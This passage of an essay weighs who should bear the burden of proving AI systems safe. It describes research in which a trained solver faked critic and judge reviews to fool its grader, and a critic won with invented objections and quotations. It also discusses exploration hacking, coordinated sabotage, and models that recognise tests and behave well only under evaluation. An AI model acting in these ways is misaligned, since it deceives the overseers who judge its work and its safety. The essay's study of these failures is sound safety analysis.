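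In one of the problems, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters during the day, in order, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed the eighth. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the afternoon's letters. The right answer is 704, since the secretary may have typed the ninth letter before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The model that trained without a critic assumed that the ninth letter always comes next and answered 128. After its solution it added imaginary reviews, in which the critic found no flaws and the judge praised the logic, and the real judge accepted the answer. This kind of impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the real judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

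Some of the critic's apparent benefit may come from slower learning. To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower when they trained with a critic, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A model that learns more slowly may take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. It is encouraging that the solver did not develop the same impersonation behavior with a critic present, but the comparison doesn't separate the critic's effect from that of slower learning.

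The judge also had a rule that resembles a burden of production. A solution could use standard undergraduate mathematics without proof, but if it relied on an advanced result without completely proving it, the judge was to mark the solution wrong. The rule was included because the model might cite theorems that don't exist. By design, the rule causes some false rejections, since a solution can cite a real theorem without proof and still reach the right answer. The rule can't explain why the critic helped, because the judge had it in both versions, and the impersonation shows that the rule alone was far from enough to protect the judge.

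### When the critic exploits the judge

In early experiments with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. A solver has nothing to learn from if the judge always rejects its answers.

Kenton and colleagues had tried to prevent unfair criticism. In the critic's usual prompt, they called it an "Honest Broker", told it to confirm correct solutions, and said that misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it hardly ever did, and it behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against every solution.

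The rewards explain why. A critic that confirms a correct solution will probably earn nothing, because the judge will accept it. A critic that complains about an ambiguity in the question may win one vote in eight and earn 0.125. A prosecutor paid only for convictions would have the same problem, whatever the code of conduct required. Reward also overrode instructions in the opposite direction. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned in training to ignore those instructions and solve the problems, because that was the easier way to win.

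When a critic is trained alongside the solver, every false rejection rewards the critic for a bad objection, just as a false acceptance rewards the solver for a bad solution. A false rejection therefore does more than withhold reward from the solver. Developers have to worry about the critic learning to cause false rejections as well as the solver learning to cause false acceptances.

A word limit was the remedy that worked. With limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for exceeding them, neither side dominated permanently, although a critic with 150 words used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. The critic could still make good points within the limit. In one example, it needed fewer than 100 words to show that a solution depended on a value the variables could never reach. But a subtle error may take more words to explain, and in that case the limit protects the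 judge from manipulation but also causes some false acceptances.

The researchers also tried rewarding the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whichever that was, but the critic improved only slowly. It could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded it for that directly, so the difficulty lay in persuading the judge, which may have been too hard to sway or too inconsistent. Rewarding correct verdicts also requires problems with known answers. Prover-estimator debate instead makes the critic lose points for doubting subclaims that the proposer can defend, but a fallible judge may not enforce those losses reliably.

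The researchers weakened the judge further by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. The critic began inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more accurate. Elasky and colleagues found no such benefit, perhaps because their critics had not been trained to win and seldom invented objections, so the solver had little to rebut.

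Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrain it. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Together, the two teams' results suggest that a critic can improve the solver's work without being honest.

### Human judges

People are susceptible to this too, just as small AI models are. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They made the arguments longer, filled them with jargon, based them on logical fallacies, or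 kept returning to a fact the reader had learned early on.

Readers moved towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Manipulation made that side more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. The four techniques had estimated effects of 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the study doesn't show which of them works.

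The effect is probably larger than it would be for arbitrary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues tested the debates on six AI judges before showing them to people. They kept a manipulated version only if it swayed at least one judge and backfired with none. But training a model would also reinforce whatever tactics worked, over far more attempts. If both debaters learned the same tricks, some of the advantage might cancel out, but the study didn't test this.

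Readers were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That looks like an even bigger bias than the ones the researchers planted. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, and the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier, which could explain part of the gap.

People who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to choose it (48% against 63%). Spotting the manipulation may have protected them, but they were asked about it after the verdict, and people may be quicker to see manipulation in an argument they have already rejected. Readers who cited physical evidence to explain their decision were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave an explanation. Asking judges to look for such evidence might help, though careful readers may be more likely to mention it.

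These readers had to choose a suspect, and neither debater had the burden of persuasion. A reader who found both accusations weak still had to choose one. In a criminal court the same reader could acquit, so rhetoric that only made one accusation seem slightly stronger than the other would not be enough to produce a false conviction.

### When should a model say "I don't know"?

A model also makes this kind of decision before any judge sees its answer, when it chooses whether to answer or admit that it doesn't know. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is an important reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

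They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9,

which is zero when p is 0.9. A model that is 95% sure expects to gain half a point by answering. One that is 80% sure expects to lose a whole point and should say that it doesn't know. (For a threshold of 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

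This is Kaplan's rule for jurors with the harms of errors expressed as marks, and Blackstone's ratio would make the penalty 10 points. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but think that harm varies too much between uses for this to be practical. They care more that the test states some threshold openly. Courts have mostly refused to give jurors a number. The concern that a number would offend the defendant doesn't apply to a model taking a test, and without a number the model can't determine how cautious to be.

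The company Artificial Analysis (2025) built a test of factual knowledge on a similar principle, with 6,000 questions on subjects such as business, law and health. The test's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that got a wrong answer, a partial answer or none.

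In late 2026 the rates for leading models differed widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Its list of the lowest rates doesn't include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but that model's accuracy of 68% and score of 46 imply that it answered 22% of the questions wrongly, a rate of about 69%. The same arithmetic shows how much the ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers.

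| | Right | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | about 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about −130 |

Fable wins by nine points with no penalty for wrong answers, but loses by eight with a penalty of 1. At a threshold of 90%, where a wrong answer loses nine points, it would have scored far higher by leaving every question blank. This is a little unfair to Fable, because nobody told it about the nine-point penalty, and it might have answered fewer questions if they had. Wrong answers also aren't always guesses, since a model can be confident and mistaken.

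A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful, since a model that never answered would score 0%. Gemini 4 Argon was outside the top three on the main score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. Perhaps it knew less than Fable, or knew many answers but withheld them, which would be equivalent to false acquittals. The published rates don't distinguish the two. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) still lists second place for accuracy among GPT-6.2 Astra's strengths, although that measure has no penalty for guessing.

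A penalty works only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right, and training with right-or-wrong rewards tends to make models worse at this. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models state a confidence with each answer and added a Brier score to the reward. This score penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is right half the time loses 0.41 on average if it states 90% confidence, but only 0.25 if it states 50%. Training this way improved accuracy and the match between confidence and results.

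A stated confidence also lets the person using the answer set the standard of proof. A programmer who can test code and discard it if it fails might accept an answer that is 30% likely to work, while a pharmacist checking a dose should want to be much closer to certain.

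## Who should have to prove that an AI system is safe?

A pharmacist who doubts a model's answer about a dose can ignore that one answer, but someone deciding whether a company may release the model has to accept or reject all its future answers and actions together, including many that nobody has tested. If the evidence leaves this person undecided, the model stays off the market when the developer has the burden of persuasion and is released when the regulator has it.

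### What a developer would have to argue

A developer that had to prove safety would probably submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from engineering, where British defence contractors, for example, write safety cases for military equipment. The writer starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. A good safety case also lists its defeaters, meaning possible facts that would undermine the argument. The writer has to look for these in their own work, whereas in a trial the other side would look for them.

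Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They want to rule out sabotage, such as faked results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, on a question that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back a paper, and the developers reset the data centre. They have trained the agent with a form of debate such as prover-estimator debate, which is meant to stop a model from winning with flaws that nobody can find. The safety case makes four main claims:

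1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use, because the developers keep putting its work through debate and retraining it.
4. So few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

A model could defeat the claim about training by never trying certain strategies, so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and they don't yet know how to rule it out reliably. One of their ideas is to train the critic further while leaving the proposer unchanged. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the critic wasn't holding back useful attacks.

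Whether good debating leads to correct answers depends on the human judges, or on the model that imitates them during training. Random mistakes should average out, but a bias that the agent can predict will not. The agent might also change a word's definition from one subclaim to the next, so that every subclaim looks true but the conclusion is false. A judge who sees only the last subclaim would miss this. Unstable arguments make the agent less useful but not less safe, because prover-estimator debate gives no answer that relies on them.

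The claim about the setting depends on a calculation. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad, and successful sabotage needs ten bad actions in one run. If the errors are independent, sabotage would succeed in about one in nine million runs. But an agent that behaved perfectly in nine runs and took ten bad actions in the tenth would have the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre to prevent coordination between runs, but acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating. The developer therefore has to show both that the average error rate is low enough and that the errors don't cluster.

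Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. The sketch also covers only low-stakes uses, because retraining after a mistake helps only if the mistake did little damage. They doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems will be limited to such uses. A regulator who required developers to prove safety would have to reject this case today, even for the closed data centre.

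### Affirmative safety

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of the most capable AI systems bear the burden of proof. Regulators would choose the categories of risk and the highest acceptable probability for each, and developers would have to show that their risks were below those limits. The proposal is based on nuclear power in the United States, where regulators require a reactor design to have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

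Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons or a widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for a major threat to democratic institutions from misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. A limit of 1 in 100,000 makes sense under the threshold formula that courts could use for convictions if the harm is about 100,000 times as bad as losing the system's benefits. Their table gives no time period for these limits, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year allows much more risk over a decade than a limit of 1 in 100,000 over a model's whole life.

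Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about a model's outputs, its internal workings and its training. They put particular weight on understanding the system, because it may have worked so far only by luck. They cite the physicist Richard Feynman's criticism of NASA after the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. Managers had been reassured when earlier flights returned safely, even though their seals were damaged.

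The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, sets a much higher standard. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. No developer could meet this burden alone, because its evidence would still have to persuade the wider scientific community. The burden also applies before anyone has built the system, so nobody could test the system itself, whereas a drug company can begin with a small trial.

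Anthropic took a milder approach in May 2025, when it added stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out the need for these safeguards in earlier models. It could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, so it applied them without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. This in effect placed the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe without the safeguards, but failing to meet the burden led to more precautions rather than a ban, which makes such a burden much easier to accept.

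### How many clean trials are enough?

A numerical limit on the chance of harm can be demanding. Suppose each safe use of a system brings 1 unit of benefit and a harmful failure does 10,000 units of harm. Using the system is worthwhile only if the chance of a harmful failure is below 1 in 10,001.

A developer could try to show this by running the system many times without a failure. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be 0.9999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%, so

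n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

About 30,000 clean trials are therefore enough. Wasil and colleagues' limit of 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000. But a test that dangerous systems rarely pass will also stop many safe ones.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 30,000 trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
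| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

A system twice as safe as required would fail this test 78% of the time. Better evidence reduces both errors, as it does in court. If the developer ran 300,000 trials and the regulator allowed up to 20 failures, a system at the limit would pass about 4% of the time and one twice as safe about 92%.

The 95% is also a choice, separate from the cost ratio. If testers began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, about 10,000 clean trials would bring the expected rate down to 1 in 10,000. Testers who were more suspicious at the start would want more trials.

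All this assumes that harm and benefit both come one use at a time. If the danger is a single catastrophe that could happen during any of a million uses, the risk per use must be below 1 in 10 billion to keep the total risk below 1 in 10,000. Showing this by testing would take about 30 billion trials without a failure. For risks of this kind, the developer cannot meet the burden of proof with trials alone and also needs an argument for why the system would not fail.

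The trials must also resemble real use. Testing 30,000 versions of the same question is closer to running one trial than 30,000, and real users will include people who want to misuse the model and will search for the rare input that makes it fail.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell tests from real use might behave well only in tests. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that models could sometimes do this. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become far more capable since then.

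Suppose a dangerous model behaves safely whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of the 30,000 trials. Only the other 3,000 are evidence of how it will behave in use. If it passes those too, they show only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, and that limit is ten times too high. The testers may not know which trials the model failed to recognise, or how many.

If the model recognises every test, it would pass all 30,000 whether it was safe or dangerous in this way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the result should leave the testers as worried as before. Like the Blue Bus Company's market share, the result is not sensitive evidence.

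A model that recognises tests may still behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, but in this example the developer has the burden of proof, so it needs a way to show this. Wasil and colleagues suggest training two models to behave identically in a set of situations, but training one of them to ignore instructions when it infers that nobody is paying attention. Developers would then have to tell the models apart using only their internal workings. If they succeeded, that would be good evidence that their method detects deception that was trained in deliberately, though deception that arises by accident might look different inside the model.

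### Duties to disclose and duties to prove

No American federal law requires a developer to evaluate a model's risks before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a December 2026 proposal. Three states have passed laws on the most powerful models, and these mainly require developers to disclose what they do about risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about these risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a division of labour in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies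 check their claims. A company that follows the law may release a model even if the evidence leaves everyone else undecided about its safety. If California believes a company has broken the law, the attorney general has to sue and prove the violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. An audit requirement is harder to satisfy than a duty to publish, but its value depends on what the auditor has to determine, because showing that a company followed its own framework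 does not show that its models are safe.

Anthropic's chief executive proposed going further in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests five principles for federal legislation, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets them out in detail. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or deployed one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators inside the companies would have roughly the same access as employees. The other two principles would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement and moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

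Amodei would let the government block a release, internal training run or internal deployment that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". This appears to leave the burden of persuasion on the government. If the tests were inconclusive, officials could not easily say that the model presented an unacceptable risk, and the company could go ahead. Congress could reverse the burden with a small change in wording, by allowing a release only if officials found the risk acceptable.

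Amodei also suggests that developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days. Combined with the power to block, this would resemble the American drug law of 1938, which gave the government a fixed period to object. A month earlier, Anthropic had reportedly shown lawmakers a draft bill that gave the government less power. According to *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026), it would have limited action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks.

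On the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, which puts the burden of proof on developers. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title on their article, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, but the principle would achieve little if each company judged its own safeguards.

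| Law or proposal | What developers must disclose or open to inspection | What must happen before release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework, risk summaries, incidents | The developer publishes its summaries but need not prove safety |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety framework, incidents | No proof of safety |
| Illinois law | Similar disclosures, annual independent audit from 2028 | No proof of safety |
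| Amodei's proposal | Risk assessments, incidents, access for evaluators | Outside testing; the government may block an unacceptable risk |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Evidence of safeguards | The developer demonstrates sufficient safeguards at each threshold |
| AI Threat Prevention Act (proposed) | Models for independent testing | Independent testing; a ban on the most dangerous systems |

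### Objections to a burden on developers

Nobody can prove that an AI system is completely safe, and Amodei says that people can never reduce risks to precisely zero. This is a good objection to demanding certainty, but prosecutors have to prove guilt even though courts can't be certain of it. A more serious objection is that developers may be unable to measure the risk. According to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI were too new to give good quantitative results. If developers still can't measure a risk of 1 in 100,000, requiring them to prove that their system's risk is lower amounts to a ban until the methods improve. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for roughly this kind of ban, but anyone who doesn't want one should choose a burden that developers could meet.

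Delay can also do harm. Patients may wait longer for treatments that AI could help find, and Amodei argues against a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The threshold formula can include both harms. If they made a false rejection ten times as harmful as in the earlier example, the acceptable risk would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 clean trials would be enough. But every developer can say that a less careful rival will get ahead. Amodei also says one company's defection could put the public at risk, which is a reason to bind all the companies at once.

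David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep competitors out. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses making small custom models cannot. The trial example is consistent with his point about costs. If each of the 30,000 trials were a long task that cost $100 to run and check, the total would be $3 million, which is 0.6% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and more than many start-ups have.

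Legislators can exempt small companies, as New York does. But VandeHei and Allen report that AI safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and modify. An exemption based on what a model can do would fit the danger better than one based on revenue, though somebody would have to test the model to see whether it qualified. Anthropic might profit from its chief executive's proposal, which is a reason to examine the details closely but does not show that the proposal is wrong.

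Sacks does hold developers responsible for safety, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would enforce this through product liability instead of an approval regime. Under ordinary liability rules, the injured person has to prove their case after the harm has happened. New European Union rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, make this easier by having courts presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, much as the judge presumed that the goldsmith's missing jewel was of the best quality.

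Liability avoids the delay and expense of approval and may work well for ordinary harms, but it works badly for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it owns. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more from a disaster costing $2 trillion than from one costing $200 billion.

Another objection is that people use "the burden of proof is on you" to avoid weighing evidence. Someone who sees AI as just another new technology will say that those who want to restrict it must prove it is dangerous, while someone who sees it as a threat to human survival will say that developers must prove it is safe. Both have already assumed an answer to how dangerous AI is. They would do better to say how likely they think the danger is, and why. This is a fair criticism of many arguments, but a regulator still needs a rule for cases in which the evidence is inconclusive.

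Who should have the burden of proof depends partly on how likely the danger is. Suppose that wrongly blocking a safe model causes a loss of 100, that releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 1,000,000, and that the side with the burden can prove its case only half the time when it is right. If 1 model in 100 is dangerous, the average loss per model is 5,000 with the burden on the regulator and about 50 with the burden on the developer. If 1 in 100,000 is dangerous, the figures are about 5 and 50, so the regulator should have the burden. The cost of gathering evidence matters too, but it would have to be large to change either result in this example. Developers should therefore have to prove safety for models that are plausibly dangerous, but not for every chatbot.

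### Does an AI system deserve a presumption of innocence?

The main reasons for presuming a defendant innocent don't apply to AI developers, because they concern what the state does to a convicted person. In *Winship*, the U.S. Supreme Court was protecting people from losing their liberty and their good name. Refusing to approve a model doesn't imprison or condemn anyone. The developer may lose a great deal of money, but courts decide disputes over money on a preponderance of the evidence, and in this dispute other people's lives may be at stake.

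A criminal defendant also usually has less money and less access to evidence than the state. Frontier developers are in the opposite position, because they have the model, the training records and, as Ziosi notes, much of the relevant technical expertise.

Even people have to prove they can act safely before doing something that could endanger others. A pilot must pass tests before carrying passengers, and this doesn't treat the pilot as a criminal. So if AI systems turned out to have interests that deserve protection, that alone would not entitle them to access power stations or biological laboratories until somebody proved them dangerous. Those interests might mean that people should need good evidence before harming such a system, but that is a separate decision.

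Some of these reasons also apply to companies. A government that can stop a product can use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. If a state accuses a developer of lying about its safety tests and demands a fine, the state should have to prove the lie. Neither protection requires the government to prove that a model is dangerous before keeping it off the market.

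The most difficult case is a developer that wants to publish a model for anyone to download. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. If courts extended this protection to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the developer could argue that the government should have the burden of proof, as film censors did in *Freedman v. Maryland*. Comparing weights to source code is doubtful, because people can read source code and exchange ideas with it, whereas almost nobody can read billions of weights. But if courts accepted the comparison, the government would have the burden of proof for models that nobody can recall after their release.
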